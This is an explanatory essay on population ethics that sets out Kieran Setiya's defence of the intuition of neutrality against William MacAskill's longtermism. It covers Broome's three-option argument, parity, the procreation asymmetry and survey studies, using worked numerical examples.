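# Kieran Setiya's defence of the intuition of neutrality against William MacAskill

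## What Setiya and MacAskill disagree about

William MacAskill and Kieran Setiya disagree about whether adding a person with a good life makes the world better, leaving aside that person's effects on anyone else. This is a basic question in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a leading figure in effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct charitable money to where it does the most good), thinks that it does. Setiya, a professor of philosophy at MIT, defends the view that it does not.

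MacAskill made his case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers. Setiya reviewed it in *The New Moral Mathematics*, published in *Boston Review* on 15 August 2022.

MacAskill's book argues for longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be among our most important moral aims today. Its premises are that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives go better. Setiya agrees that these premises are simple and thinks most people who worry about climate change would accept them. He disputes how much MacAskill derives from them, especially the conclusion that we should do what we can to ensure that "future civilization will be big".

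Setiya and MacAskill agree that future people count in one sense. If people will be alive in the year 2300 whatever we do, we should care whether our choices leave them in comfort or in misery. The two disagree about cases where our choices determine whether anybody is alive in 2300 at all. MacAskill holds that the good lives those people would have had are themselves a reason to bring that future about. Setiya holds that people matter once they exist, or if they are going to exist, but that this doesn't settle whether the world is better for having more of them.

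MacAskill's book covers both kinds of choice. A review in City Journal explains the book's programme with a graph of the quality of human life over time. Ensuring survival lengthens the line, changing humanity's trajectory raises it, and MacAskill wants the largest possible area underneath. Setiya's objection mainly concerns the line's length, which represents how long humanity survives.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

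On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total, so it is natural to measure the area under a line. If a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it counts as zero, a world of 10 billion people at level 90 contains 900 billion units of well-being. Adding one person at level 50 makes the world better by 50 units, as much as if 50 people already alive each gained one unit.

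Utilitarianism adds to the total view the claim that we are morally required to bring about the best outcome. Someone can hold the total view and still think we may favour our own children, or must not violate one person's rights to help others. Setiya grants that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, and calls their view a "bounded altruism".

The best-known difficulty for the total view is the repugnant conclusion, named by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. The philosopher Katie Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, defines it as the claim that for any population of people living good lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better, all else being equal. For example, the 10 billion people at level 90 have a total of 900 billion. A world of more than 900 billion people at level 1 has a higher total, so it is better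 according to the total view, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

Setiya quickly rejects the total view for this reason. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Puzzles for Everyone*, complains that Setiya sets up "a false choice" between total utilitarianism and neutrality, when MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism. The complaint has some merit. MacAskill ends his discussion of population ethics by asking what to do when we are unsure which theory is true. His answer, quoted in Magnus Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, is "a low but positive critical level". A critical level is a threshold of well-being. A new life improves the world only if its well-being is above the threshold, and only by the difference. With the threshold at 5, a life at level 50 adds 45 units instead of 50.

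This makes little difference to the dispute with Setiya, however. Michael Plant, reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, considers the position practically identical to the total view. A trillion lives counted at 45 units each add up to nearly as much as a trillion at 50, and if Setiya is right, they should not be counted at either value.

### The intuition of neutrality

Setiya's alternative is the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good enough life makes the world, in itself, neither better nor worse. It goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in *The Monist* in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The Oxford philosopher John Broome later gave the intuition its name. Broome (2005) called it our most common intuition and said that he shared it, though he raised serious problems for it in the same article.

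A small case shows how the intuition of neutrality differs from the total view. One world contains two people, at wellbeing levels 2 and 3. Another contains the same two people at the same levels, and a third person at level 4. On the total view, the second world is better because its total wellbeing is 9 rather than 5. On the intuition of neutrality, the second world is neither better nor worse than the first.

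The words "in itself" mean that neutrality sets aside the goodness of a new person's own life, but not her effects on other people. Broome is explicit that these effects count for or against her existence, as when she delights her family or uses up resources that others need. So somebody who accepts neutrality can still say that a couple's child made the world better by making the parents happy, or that a country with too few young workers has reason to want more births.

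The intuition covers only lives that are "good enough", since hardly anyone is neutral about creating a person whose life will be nothing but pain. Defenders therefore speak of a neutral range, a range of well-being within which an added life makes the world neither better nor worse. They must also choose where the range begins and ends. Steele points out that if it starts at zero and has no upper limit, neutrality goes together with what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one. If the range stopped at some high level, adding an exceptionally good life would make the world better.

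### Why the value of extra lives decides so much

Setiya opens his review with the number of people who could live in the future. There are about 8 billion people now, and a typical mammalian species lasts about a million years. If humanity survives for another million years at only a tenth of its present population, there will be 8 trillion more people, a thousand for every person alive today. (The figure follows if each life lasts about a century, so that a population of 800 million is replaced ten thousand times.) This is a conservative estimate by longtermist standards. MacAskill's own estimate, quoted in *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, is 80 trillion, because he keeps the population at its present size.

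The next step is to multiply the number of lives by a probability, which gives an expected value. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives, for example, is worth ten lives in expectation. Setiya imagines a choice between saving a million lives today and reducing the probability of premature human extinction by 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. One millionth of 8 trillion lives is 8 million, so the reduction in risk is worth eight times as much as the certain rescue. This reasoning implies that one should let the million people die. Even a reduction of one in 8 million would equal the rescue in expected value. With MacAskill's figure of 80 trillion, the one-in-a-million reduction is worth eighty times as much as the rescue.

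Setiya presents this as a result of utilitarian reasoning, and adds that a strict utilitarian would have to kill a million people for the same reduction if there were no other bad effects. He does not attribute that view to MacAskill. But respect for rights rules out only the killing. A donor giving away a tenth of her income violates nobody's rights whichever cause she picks. She still has to choose between saving the million lives and slightly reducing the risk, and if she decides by multiplication, she will still choose to reduce the risk.

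The calculation multiplies the number of future people, the size of the change in extinction risk, and the value of each additional life. Critics of longtermism can dispute any of the three. They can doubt that humanity will last a million years, or that anybody knows how to lower the risk of extinction by a known amount. Setiya disputes the value of each additional life. If an extra good life does not make the world better, then 8 trillion of them do not either, and multiplying by 8 trillion was a mistake however reliable the other two numbers are.

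Not everything disappears from the calculation. An extinction in the near future would kill the 8 billion people now alive, and their deaths are bad on any view. A one-in-a-million reduction in that risk saves 8,000 of them in expectation. Set against a million people whom we could save for certain, 8,000 loses by a factor of 125. The same choice, with the same probabilities, now comes out the other way. (To enter the extra lives as a plain zero is a simplification, since "neither better nor worse" need not mean "exactly as good".)

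Setiya also makes the point without a calculation, in a passage that Steele quotes. He compares world peace, the death of 99 percent of the world's population, and human extinction. Most people rank them in that order but disagree about how far apart they are. Many would say that the drop from peace to the death of 99 percent is the larger one, and the death toll supports them, since that drop kills about 7.9 billion people and the further drop to extinction kills another 80 million. Longtermists think the drop to extinction is larger, because the survivors of the first catastrophe may rebuild, making it only "a temporary loss of population", whereas extinction also means that trillions of people are never born. This reversal depends entirely on counting those unborn people as a loss, which neutrality forbids.

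### What Setiya concludes

Setiya concludes that if neutrality is right, small risks of extinction do not outweigh everything else in ethics, and the truth is "much closer to common sense than MacAskill would have us believe". In that case, he says, we should be concerned with "making the lives of those who will exist better", or with the fate of those who will be worse off, and not with the number of good lives there will be.

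This is compatible with much of MacAskill's agenda. In the same passage Setiya allows that we may be doing much less than we should about lethal pandemics, nuclear war and value lock-in (the danger that one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time). A pandemic or a nuclear war would kill people who already exist or would have existed anyway, and a bad set of values would make life worse for the people living under it. None of these reasons assumes that it is better for trillions more people to be born. But Setiya gives up the claim that such risks outrank nearly every other cause even when the chance of making a difference is minute.

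Setiya also thinks that extinction would matter for reasons beyond the deaths it would involve. In a talk that December, which Long Now Boston's *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022) summarises, he suggested that we should care about "the continuation of the human story" rather than how many human lives there are. Survival alone would not satisfy him, because humanity has unfinished business, including injustice, ignorance, untapped creativity and an inhibited capacity for love. This is a reason to prevent extinction, and perhaps a weighty one, but unlike MacAskill's, it does not depend on the number of future people. If each future century had ten times as many people, MacAskill's reason would be about ten times as strong, while Setiya's would be unchanged.

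### MacAskill's arguments against neutrality

MacAskill knew that neutrality threatened his conclusion. The eighth chapter of his book, "Is It Good to Make Happy People?", takes its title from the second half of Narveson's slogan, and in it he argues that the answer is yes. Hyde (2023), in *What We Owe the Future*, a review for the journal *Philosophical Inquiries*, counts five arguments in the chapter. The passages that Vinding quotes from it support Hyde's account of the first three. Hyde's account of the fifth differs from the book. His version uses a life of suffering and a life of bliss, whereas MacAskill's, according to Wolfendale (2022) in *practical reasoning*, uses a child who will suffer from migraines if the mother conceives too soon.

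1. **The procreation asymmetry.** If it is bad to create a life of suffering, MacAskill sees no reason to deny that it is good to create a flourishing one.
2. **His nephews and nieces.** When he imagines them going on to live rewarding lives, it seems to him that the world is at least a little better because they exist.
3. **A survey.** Psychologists found that people were as positive about creating a new happy person as they were negative about creating a new unhappy one.
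4. **The fragility of identity.** Slight changes in the timing of conception change who is born, so policies that improve the distant future mostly do so by bringing different, happier people into existence.
5. **The three-option argument.** A couple can have no child, a child with migraines, or, by waiting, a child without them. MacAskill argues, following Broome, that neutrality about both children leads to a contradiction.

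## The formal argument: can neutrality be stated without contradiction?

MacAskill's three-option argument is potentially the most damaging of the five, because intuitive appeal cannot save a view that contradicts itself. In MacAskill's example, the migraines would come from a vitamin deficiency, which the woman can correct with supplements if the couple wait. The child they have later would be a different person. As Wolfendale reports the argument, it runs as follows:

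1. Having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having no child.
2. Having no child is exactly as good as having the child without migraines.
3. So having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the child without them.
4. But it is better to have the child without migraines.

Neutrality is supposed to imply the first two claims. The third follows from them because "exactly as good as" is transitive, just as "exactly as heavy as" is. The fourth, which hardly anyone would deny, contradicts the third, so MacAskill rejects neutrality.

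Broome had set out an argument of this form in *Weighing Lives* (2004) and, more briefly, in *Should We Value Population?* (2005). In the article, he imagines four existing people and a possible fifth, who could live at either of two levels within the neutral range. He concludes only that if "neutral" means "exactly as good", at most one level of well-being can be neutral. That level would be a critical level, like the one MacAskill favours.

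### Setiya's reply

Setiya replies that neutrality treats the birth of a child whose life is good enough as on a par with childlessness, not as exactly equal to it. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. A small improvement to one therefore need not make it better than the other.

He illustrates this with a choice of career. Being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but it does not follow that a philosopher's pay makes no difference to how good a career philosophy is. Wolfendale makes the same point about employment in *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's book. Someone can think that neither career is better than the other without thinking that an unemployed philosopher is doing as well as an employed one. In the analogy, poetry corresponds to having no child, philosophy to having one, and the philosopher's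 pay to the child's well-being.

Small numbers make it possible to check that the reply is consistent. Let the couple's own well-being be 2 and 3, and let a third number stand for the child's:

- A = (2, 3, –), no child
- B = (2, 3, 4), a child with migraines
- C = (2, 3, 5), a child without migraines

So Setiya holds that A is on a par with B, that A is on a par with C, and that C is better than B. These claims are consistent if at least one ranking of worlds makes all three true.

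Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, supplies the idea for a consistent statement of neutrality. On his account, one thing is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Suppose that people may reasonably disagree about the critical level, and that any level from 1 to 8 is permissible. For each permissible level, we score a world by subtracting that level from each person's well-being and adding up the results.

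| World | Score at critical level 1 | Score at critical level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A (no child) | 3 | −11 |
| B (child with migraines) | 6 | −15 |
| C (child without migraines) | 7 | −14 |

One world is better than another if it scores higher at every permissible level. B scores higher than A at level 1 and lower at level 8, so A and B are on a par. The same is true of A and C. But C is better than B, because it scores one point more at every level. Both worlds contain three people, so the critical level affects their scores equally. All three of Setiya's claims hold under this scoring, so they do not contradict one another.

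### Does the reply violate transitivity?

A commenter under Chappell's *Puzzles for Everyone* objected that this view violates transitivity and that Setiya ignores this. Transitivity says that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. For example, if hot coffee is better than lukewarm coffee, and lukewarm coffee is better than none, then hot coffee is better than none. Violating the principle would be a serious problem for the view. According to the philosopher Daniel Munoz, almost everyone who discusses transitivity endorses it.

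The objection rests on a confusion between "better than" and "on a par with". Setiya's position includes only one claim of betterness, that C is better than B, and a violation of the transitivity of "better than" would need at least two such claims in a chain. Being on a par is not transitive, since B is on a par with A, and A is on a par with C, but B is not on a par with C.

There are good reasons to expect this of parity that don't depend on procreation. The philosopher Ruth Chang introduced the notion for ordinary comparisons between unlike things, and the economist Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, explains it with an excellent French meal, an excellent Italian meal, and a second French meal slightly better than the first. Suppose that neither French meal is better or worse than the Italian one. They can't both be exactly as good as the Italian meal, because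 then they would be equally good. So at least one of them is neither better than the Italian meal, nor worse, nor exactly as good. If the two can still be compared, they are said to be on a par. The Italian meal plays the same role here as childlessness does in MacAskill's case.

Another participant in the forum thread answered the objection by pointing out that Chang never meant parity to be transitive. This is right, but a full answer must also show that "better than" remains transitive. Qizilbash includes this requirement in one version of the parity view, unlike proposals to solve puzzles in population ethics by giving up transitivity. The scoring method above shows how "better than" can be transitive. If one world scores higher than a second at every permissible critical level, and the second scores higher than a third at every such level, the first must also score higher than the third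 at every such level.

### What Broome assumes and what he grants

MacAskill's argument therefore depends on the step from "neither better nor worse" to "exactly as good". That step relies on completeness, the principle that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly as good. Broome says that we may "naturally suppose" this about adding a person, shows that it leads to a contradiction, and then drops the supposition. He notes that philosophers already recognise incommensurable options. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French forces in Britain. Broome grants that, if we read neutrality as incommensurability, the three claims are consistent and the neutral range survives this example.

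So Broome, who set out the argument, had accepted this answer to it 17 years before Setiya gave it. He still rejects neutrality, but because of what he calls greedy neutrality, a separate problem about combining neutral additions with gains and losses to other people.

Broome's theory gives a similar result for the couple's choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, Broome thinks there is a single neutral level but its location is indeterminate. Each column of the table is then one way of settling where the level is. C is better than B however we settle it, but there is no definite answer to whether B is better than A. Broome says, in a passage Rabinowicz quotes, that the choice between the two accounts "does not make much difference in practice". The three-option argument gives no reason to prefer Broome's account to Setiya's.

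Another option is to keep exact equality but restrict neutrality. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, accepts that Broome's argument refutes unrestricted neutrality. On Roberts's view, a world with an additional child is exactly as good as one without only if certain restrictions are met, and adding a perfectly happy person can make things worse even when it is worse for nobody. Such a restriction could exclude the birth of the child with migraines because the couple could have had a better-off child instead. This would avoid the contradiction without appealing to parity, but the value of a birth would then depend on what else the parents could have done.

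### Is having a child like choosing a career?

Neutrality could be consistent and still false. One reason to doubt it is that the analogy with careers may not hold. Philosophy and poetry offer different kinds of achievement, so it is no surprise that neither is better. Broome thinks adding a person is different, because one world then contains more of whatever value people have. He argues that the natural reading of neutrality in such cases is equality, and that calling the worlds incommensurable "seems a fudge" unless somebody can explain why they are.

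Qizilbash answers that comparisons can be rough even when only one value is at stake. We might judge the French and Italian meals purely by the pleasure they give and still find neither better, because the pleasures are of different kinds. Comparing a world in which someone exists with one in which she doesn't is also complex in a way that comparing two worlds with the same people isn't. Rabinowicz instead argues that the worlds are incommensurable because it is permissible to set the critical level in different places. Broome finds this implausible because he thinks opposite preferences are permissible in matters of taste but not in morality. Qizilbash concedes that Rabinowicz's explanation leaves open why either preference should be permissible when we add a person, and Setiya's analogy doesn't answer that question.

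### Can parity support a wide neutral range?

The career analogy raises a further difficulty. Philosophy and poetry may remain on a par if a philosopher's pay rises slightly, but philosophy may well become the better choice if the pay rises enormously. Qizilbash calls this the "mark of parity". When two things are on a par, a slight change to one need not make either better than the other, but any significant change will.

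If this is true of new lives, the neutral range is narrow. Suppose that adding a person at level 4 is on a par with not adding her, and that the world would be significantly better with her at level 50 than at level 4. By the mark of parity, the world is then better with her at 50 than without her, so 4 and 50 cannot both be in the neutral range. Broome objects that most people think the range is wide enough to include lives of very different quality.

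The objection matters a great deal for Setiya's case against longtermism. On the version of the parity view that Qizilbash starts from, lives in the neutral range are "merely satisfactory", and adding a flourishing life makes the world better. MacAskill expects future people to have good lives on the whole. If trillions of them would flourish, their lives would count in favour of a big future, which is the conclusion Setiya wanted to resist, even if his view is free of contradiction. The range may even be too narrow for the original example, because if the migraines are bad enough, the two possible children differ too much in well-being for both to fall within it.

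Qizilbash offers several ways to widen the range. One is that many different kinds of life are merely satisfactory, so the range could be wide in the everyday sense. This does not help Setiya much, because flourishing lives would still be above the range. Another is to deny that a significant improvement in one person's life always makes the world significantly better. An added life might then have to be superlative, not just flourishing, to improve the world.

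The most useful proposal for Setiya weakens the mark of parity. It requires only that some significant improvement or worsening would make one option better than the other. Making the child miserable would make the world worse than if she had never existed, which is enough to make the worlds with and without her comparable. No improvement in her life has to make the world better, so the neutral range needs no upper limit. Rabinowicz's account does not rely on the mark of parity, so it can also allow a wide range.

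Parity can therefore support the kind of neutrality Setiya needs, but the choice to have a child then resembles his example less. In the example, a large enough salary could make philosophy better than poetry, but on this view no amount of happiness could make having a child better than having none. A defender of neutrality needs a further reason to accept this difference.

### Wolfendale's conditional duty

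Wolfendale would answer MacAskill by appealing to duties rather than the value of outcomes. The couple may choose whether to have a child, but if they have one, they ought to conceive it in a way that avoids the migraines. Wolfendale credits the philosopher Johann Frick's 2020 work on the procreation asymmetry with developing this approach in more detail.

A conditional duty of this kind gives the right verdicts without contradiction. The couple may remain childless or wait to conceive, but they may not conceive now if they could easily wait. If waiting were impossible, they would be free to choose either a child with migraines or no child. None of this requires us to say how good childlessness is compared with having a child.

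The conditional duty is an incomplete defence of neutrality, though, because MacAskill can accept it. In a passage that Wolfendale quotes, he denies that we are morally required to have happy children and claims only that the world is better if we do. Broome, who has given up neutrality as a claim about goodness, similarly suggests that part of it may still hold as a claim about our responsibilities. Even if the couple would improve the world by having a child, they may do nothing wrong by choosing not to.

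Wolfendale's deeper complaint is that MacAskill tries to rank whole outcomes on a single scale and ignores the value of individual actions. If that complaint is right, there are no overall values to multiply in the calculations behind longtermism. But Setiya needs a much less ambitious claim. By appealing to parity, he can agree that some outcomes are better than others and still deny that, for every pair, either one is better or the two are equally good.

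### The fragility of identity

MacAskill also argues against neutrality from the fragility of identity. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he lists "Clumsy Gods", the part of his chapter that discusses this fragility, as one of three parts that make the case against neutrality.

In *Persons in Prospect*, the philosopher David Velleman gives an example of how our policies change who is born. Suppose we waste resources today and people in the twenty-second century run short. If we had lowered our thermostats and showered less often, their ancestors would have conceived different children and these particular people would never have existed, so we could not have saved the resources for them. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

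Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, describes a policy that causes Bob to exist instead of Angela. Even if Bob's life is happier than Angela's would have been, the policy isn't better for Angela, who never exists, and Plant thinks existing is not better for Bob than never existing. Yet the policy seems to be an improvement. According to Wolfendale, MacAskill argues that neutrality cannot explain why. If adding Angela and adding Bob are both neutral, all such policies would be equally worthwhile, including those meant to protect future generations from climate change.

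Setiya's reply to the three-option argument deals with part of this. Even if each person's existence is on a par with her non-existence, Angela's future need not be exactly as good as Bob's. This stops MacAskill from proving that the two futures are equal, but it doesn't show that Bob's is better. The career analogy doesn't show this either, because it concerns one person who could be paid more or less, whereas Angela and Bob are different people.

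In Broome's version of the argument, the same fifth person exists in both worlds, so one world is better because it is better for her. Rabinowicz notes that the principle behind this judgement applies only to worlds with the same population. It can't be used to compare Angela's world with Bob's, or the two children in MacAskill's example, who are also different people. Qizilbash says that the parity view leaves open whether such worlds are on a par. Defenders of neutrality therefore need to add the principle that if the same number of people will exist either way, it is better for them to be better off, whoever they are.

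This principle is consistent with neutrality, and the scoring method used earlier already includes it. If one future contains 1,000 people at level 40 and another contains 1,000 different people at level 60, the second scores 20,000 points more whatever the critical level, because both contain the same number of people.

Wolfendale's distinction between two kinds of duty gives a reason to accept the principle. A *de re* duty is owed to particular people, while a *de dicto* duty is owed to whoever fits a description. A school can have a duty to keep next year's pupils safe before anyone knows who they will be, even if its admissions policy determines who they are. We could have a similar duty to leave good conditions for whoever comes after us. Such a duty would give us a reason to prefer the happier of the two futures, but no reason to ensure that anyone comes after us, so it fits Setiya's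 concern with "making the lives of those who will exist better".

The principle doesn't cover policies that also change how many people there will be. Suppose the neutral range runs from 20 to 70, and the choice is between the 1,000 people at level 60 and 1,500 different people at level 50. The larger population scores 5,000 points more if the critical level is 20 but 20,000 points less if it is 70, so the two futures are on a par, even though everyone in the smaller one is better off than anyone in the larger one.

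## Judgements about cases: children already born, Setiya's earlier papers and surveys

MacAskill thinks neutrality gives the wrong answer about children we know, even if it is consistent. It seems to him that the world is a little better because his nephews and nieces exist, even apart from their effects on other people. If he is right, neutrality is false of these children, and nothing about them makes them an exception.

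In a passage that City Journal quotes, Setiya writes, "Once someone is born, you should welcome their existence as a good thing." He adds that it doesn't follow that you should have seen this as "an improvement in the world before they came into existence". MacAskill's nieces are already born, so Setiya would expect him to be glad of them, but that gladness doesn't show whether, before they were conceived, anyone had a reason to create them.

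The example also mixes two questions. MacAskill pictures the children's happiness "continuing into their futures". A defender of neutrality can agree that this makes the world better, because a child who is deprived of a happy future loses something. Neutrality is about whether it was better that she came into existence. A cleaner test would be a nephew who was never conceived because his parents stopped at two children. MacAskill's argument implies that the world is a little worse without him, but this is much less obvious.

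### Can both attitudes be rational?

The City Journal reviewer asks how adding something good and nothing bad could fail to be an improvement. This is hard for Setiya to answer because the two worlds we are comparing do not change when the child is born. If the world with her is better than the world without her, it was already better before her conception, and anyone who could foresee her life could have known this. So Setiya can't mean that her birth turns a neutral addition into an improvement, unless he thinks that which world is better depends on when we ask.

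But people can welcome someone without making a comparison. A host can be wholly glad that a friend has come to dinner without thinking the evening better than the one she would have spent alone with a book, because her gladness is about the friend and not about how the two evenings compare. Similarly, parents can think their daughter's existence good and still regard it as on a par with childlessness.

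Rabinowicz's account of parity makes this more precise. On his definition, two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. A couple may prefer childlessness beforehand and prefer the world with their daughter afterwards, and neither preference is a mistake. But Setiya says we "should" welcome a person's existence. If this means that everyone is required to prefer the world with the daughter once she is born, then by Rabinowicz's definition that world is better, and MacAskill wins the argument. Setiya therefore has to say either that the later preference is only permissible or that the welcome we owe a person isn't a preference between worlds. The second fits his wording better, because he speaks of welcoming someone's existence, not of preferring it to an alternative.

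### A child conceived too soon

Eight years before the review, in *The Ethics of Existence*, Setiya (2014) described a choice that helps test his reply. A doctor tells you that any child you conceive in the next two months will have a serious, incurable disability. People with this disability regard their lives as good and happy and don't regret existing, but they face hardships they would rather have avoided. You have no urgent reason to have a child now, and waiting won't affect how many children you eventually have. What should you do?

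In *Preventing the Existence of People with Disabilities*, McMahan discusses a parallel case with a delay of three months. As in MacAskill's migraine example, the child born later would be a different person. McMahan says that most people believe it would be better to wait.

A reader can turn Setiya's case against MacAskill by supposing that you go ahead and conceive at once:

1. Before conceiving, you had good reason to wait.
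2. Your daughter is born and you love her. You are glad that she exists, and you wouldn't exchange her for the child you would have had by waiting.
3. There is nothing irrational about this attitude.
4. If it showed that conceiving her had been the better choice, you would have been right not to wait.
5. You were not right, so the attitude doesn't show that.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace uses the term "affirmation dynamic" for the way gladness of this kind extends to the earlier events that made its object possible. As Thomas Nagel explains in the London Review of Books, Wallace thinks the dynamic applies only to unconditional affirmation, such as our attachment to the people we love. A father can celebrate the firefighter who rescued his children and still deeply regret the negligence that caused the fire. But a girl who has a child much too young can't affirm her child's existence unconditionally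 and also wish she had waited. Wallace concludes that people are sometimes unable to regret, on balance, things that they ought not to have done, which supports step 5.

MacAskill can answer that, on the total view, having this daughter is better than having no child, and having the healthier child later would have been better still. You are then right to be glad of her if the alternative was no child, and love misleads you only when you compare her with the other child. So the case doesn't prove that MacAskill's gladness about his nephews and nieces is misleading too. But it does show that love can make us prefer an outcome that wasn't better, so he needs some further reason to trust his feeling about children he loves.

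### Love and acquaintance

In another 2014 paper, *Love and the Value of a Life*, Setiya argues that someone's humanity is "sufficient reason for love", so it can be rational to love a person even if she has no special merits or relationship to us. Love makes us vulnerable to another person's needs and disposes us to give them extra weight, as when a man saves his wife from drowning before he saves anyone else. If her humanity justifies his love, it also justifies this priority. Strangers are human too, so it can be rational to give any of them the same priority.

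Setiya applies this to an example from John Taurek, who argued in 1977 that the number of people we can save doesn't count. You can save either David, whom you know and like, or several strangers. Setiya thinks you are not obliged to save the strangers, and that you might do the same for anyone as you do for David. But he is more cautious than Taurek. He allows that it may be rational to save the greater number because it is greater, and that the total good at stake may sometimes make it wrong to save the one.

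Setiya concludes that even if your money would save more lives in distant countries, it doesn't follow that you should give it to Oxfam rather than to local charities or individuals in need. Effective altruists would dispute this. His objection to deciding by numbers is separate from neutrality, because everyone in the example already exists.

Setiya (2023), in *Other People*, argues that personal acquaintance plays a role in both love and concern for individuals as such. He develops the idea through the work of the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Though published after the review, the paper has been listed in the PhilPapers index since January 2017. Its emphasis differs from that of his 2014 paper, where he held that someone's humanity alone was sufficient reason to love them and that knowing David gave you no special reason to favour him. The two papers are compatible if acquaintance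 is how we come to respond to someone's humanity, and not a further reason for loving them.

These claims are about love and concern for actual people, but a reader might extend them to possible people. A nephew who is never conceived has no needs, and nobody can be acquainted with him. If altruism is concern for individuals, we can have it for a niece who has been born but not for him. This would explain why our attitude should change once someone exists.

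But nobody alive today is acquainted with the people of 2300 either, and Setiya thinks we should care whether they live in comfort or misery. He therefore needs a more general concern that covers people we will never meet. A longtermist can then ask, as Chappell does, why this concern shouldn't also favour the existence of happy people.

### The procreation asymmetry

Setiya's reply also seems to work equally well for miserable lives. If a child is born into a life of nothing but pain, we should be sorry, once she exists, that she does. By Setiya's reasoning, it doesn't follow that her birth, viewed beforehand, was a change for the worse, yet it plainly was. So he needs an independent reason to treat happy and miserable lives differently, as the procreation asymmetry does. MacAskill claims that no good argument could support such a difference.

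This is too strong, as an argument in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) shows. The argument starts from the principle that one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. Suppose that existing can be worse for a person than never existing, if her life is bad, but can never be better for her. Then creating a miserable person makes things worse, but creating a happy one doesn't make things better.

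The second premise is controversial. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2019) describes the two main positions on whether existence can be better for someone than non-existence. On the first, a good life is better for a person than not existing and a bad life is worse, while on the second, existence can't be better or worse for her at all. The asymmetry requires a position between these two, and Caviola and colleagues credit Nebel with showing that such a position is much more defensible than it first appears.

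The asymmetry also seems to imply that we should never have children. Every life contains some pain, and Setiya writes in *Creation* of the "terrible costs" that parents impose along with the gift of life. If the bad things in a life are reasons against creating it and the good things are not reasons for creating it, the case against every birth is unopposed. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, explains that Johann Frick and others respond that the good things can "dampen", or weaken, the reasons against having a child without being reasons to have one.

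### Do most people share the intuition?

Setiya calls MacAskill's claims in population ethics "contentious, counterintuitive", and Broome describes neutrality as our most common intuition. Both remarks are partly about what people think, which surveys can test.

The economist Dean Spears did so in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2020). His participants read about a couple who had two children and were unsure whether to have another. They then classified each of several facts that the couple might somehow learn about the new child as an ethical reason for having it, an ethical reason against, or ethically irrelevant. In samples of 232 and 186 people, about three-quarters counted an especially happy life as a reason for and an especially unhappy life as a reason against. Only 12.5 percent and 15.1 percent gave the answers that fit the asymmetry, counting the happy life as irrelevant and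 the unhappy life as a reason against.

Aaron objects that these three answers aren't enough. The couple are hesitating, perhaps because they fear that the child will be ill or unhappy. News that the child will be very happy removes that fear, or weakens other reasons against having the child. Participants who see this can't call the news irrelevant or a reason against, so they will probably choose "reason for" even if they accept the asymmetry. They might also be thinking of the joy a happy child would bring to the family, or have religious reasons for favouring births.

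In a later experiment, Spears told participants to assume that everyone except the baby would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference. Aaron replies that the couple might not know that others would be equally well off, which seems a minor point. Spears's other results support him better. Two studies, of 239 and 264 people, asked about lives rated from 0 to 10. On Aaron's reading of Spears's graphs, the share who counted even a 10 as a reason to have the child was never above roughly 47 percent. Much of the original three-quarters may therefore have been due to how the question was asked.

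In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) says that he wanted to find out whether a robust and widely shared intuition supports the asymmetry, not to prove it false. He says that support is only partial, whether a quarter, a half or three-quarters of people find the asymmetry intuitive. If isolating the intuition takes so much philosophical sophistication, he doubts that people have it before they encounter the theory. He adds that participants who answered tricky arithmetic questions correctly were more likely to reject the asymmetry.

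This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that nearly everybody shares the intuition. But isolating the opposite intuition, that a child's happiness is in itself a reason to create her, takes equally careful wording. Spears also claims that nothing supports the asymmetry except its intuitiveness. He cites Aaron's remark that several of its defences rely on intuition, but that remark doesn't cover all of them, and the argument from what is better or worse for someone starts from other premises.

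### The study MacAskill cites

MacAskill relies on the 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues, which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In two of the experiments, participants considered adding one person to a world. They used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). They rated the world after the addition from 1 (much worse than before) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The first row of the table gives the average ratings of 157 Americans who considered both additions. The other rows come from an experiment in which 369 people considered one addition each.

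| World before the addition | Adding a person at +100 | Adding a person at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people at 0 | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| No people | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion people at 0 | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it, so MacAskill describes this result accurately. The empty world is the most awkward case for Setiya, because participants gave the happy person her highest rating there even though she had no family or neighbours to benefit.

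But the new person in these experiments is as happy as anyone can be, and far happier than anyone else in her world. Another experiment used less extreme lives. Its 482 participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at +10. On a scale where 4 again meant equally good and higher numbers favoured the larger population, the average answer was 2.71 among people told to rely on intuition and 3.39 among those told to reflect. So participants tended to think that adding the extra people made the outcome worse, even though their lives were worth living. This fits neither neutrality nor the total view, and suggests that participants cared about average happiness. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good for such less happy people to come into existence, participants on average said yes.

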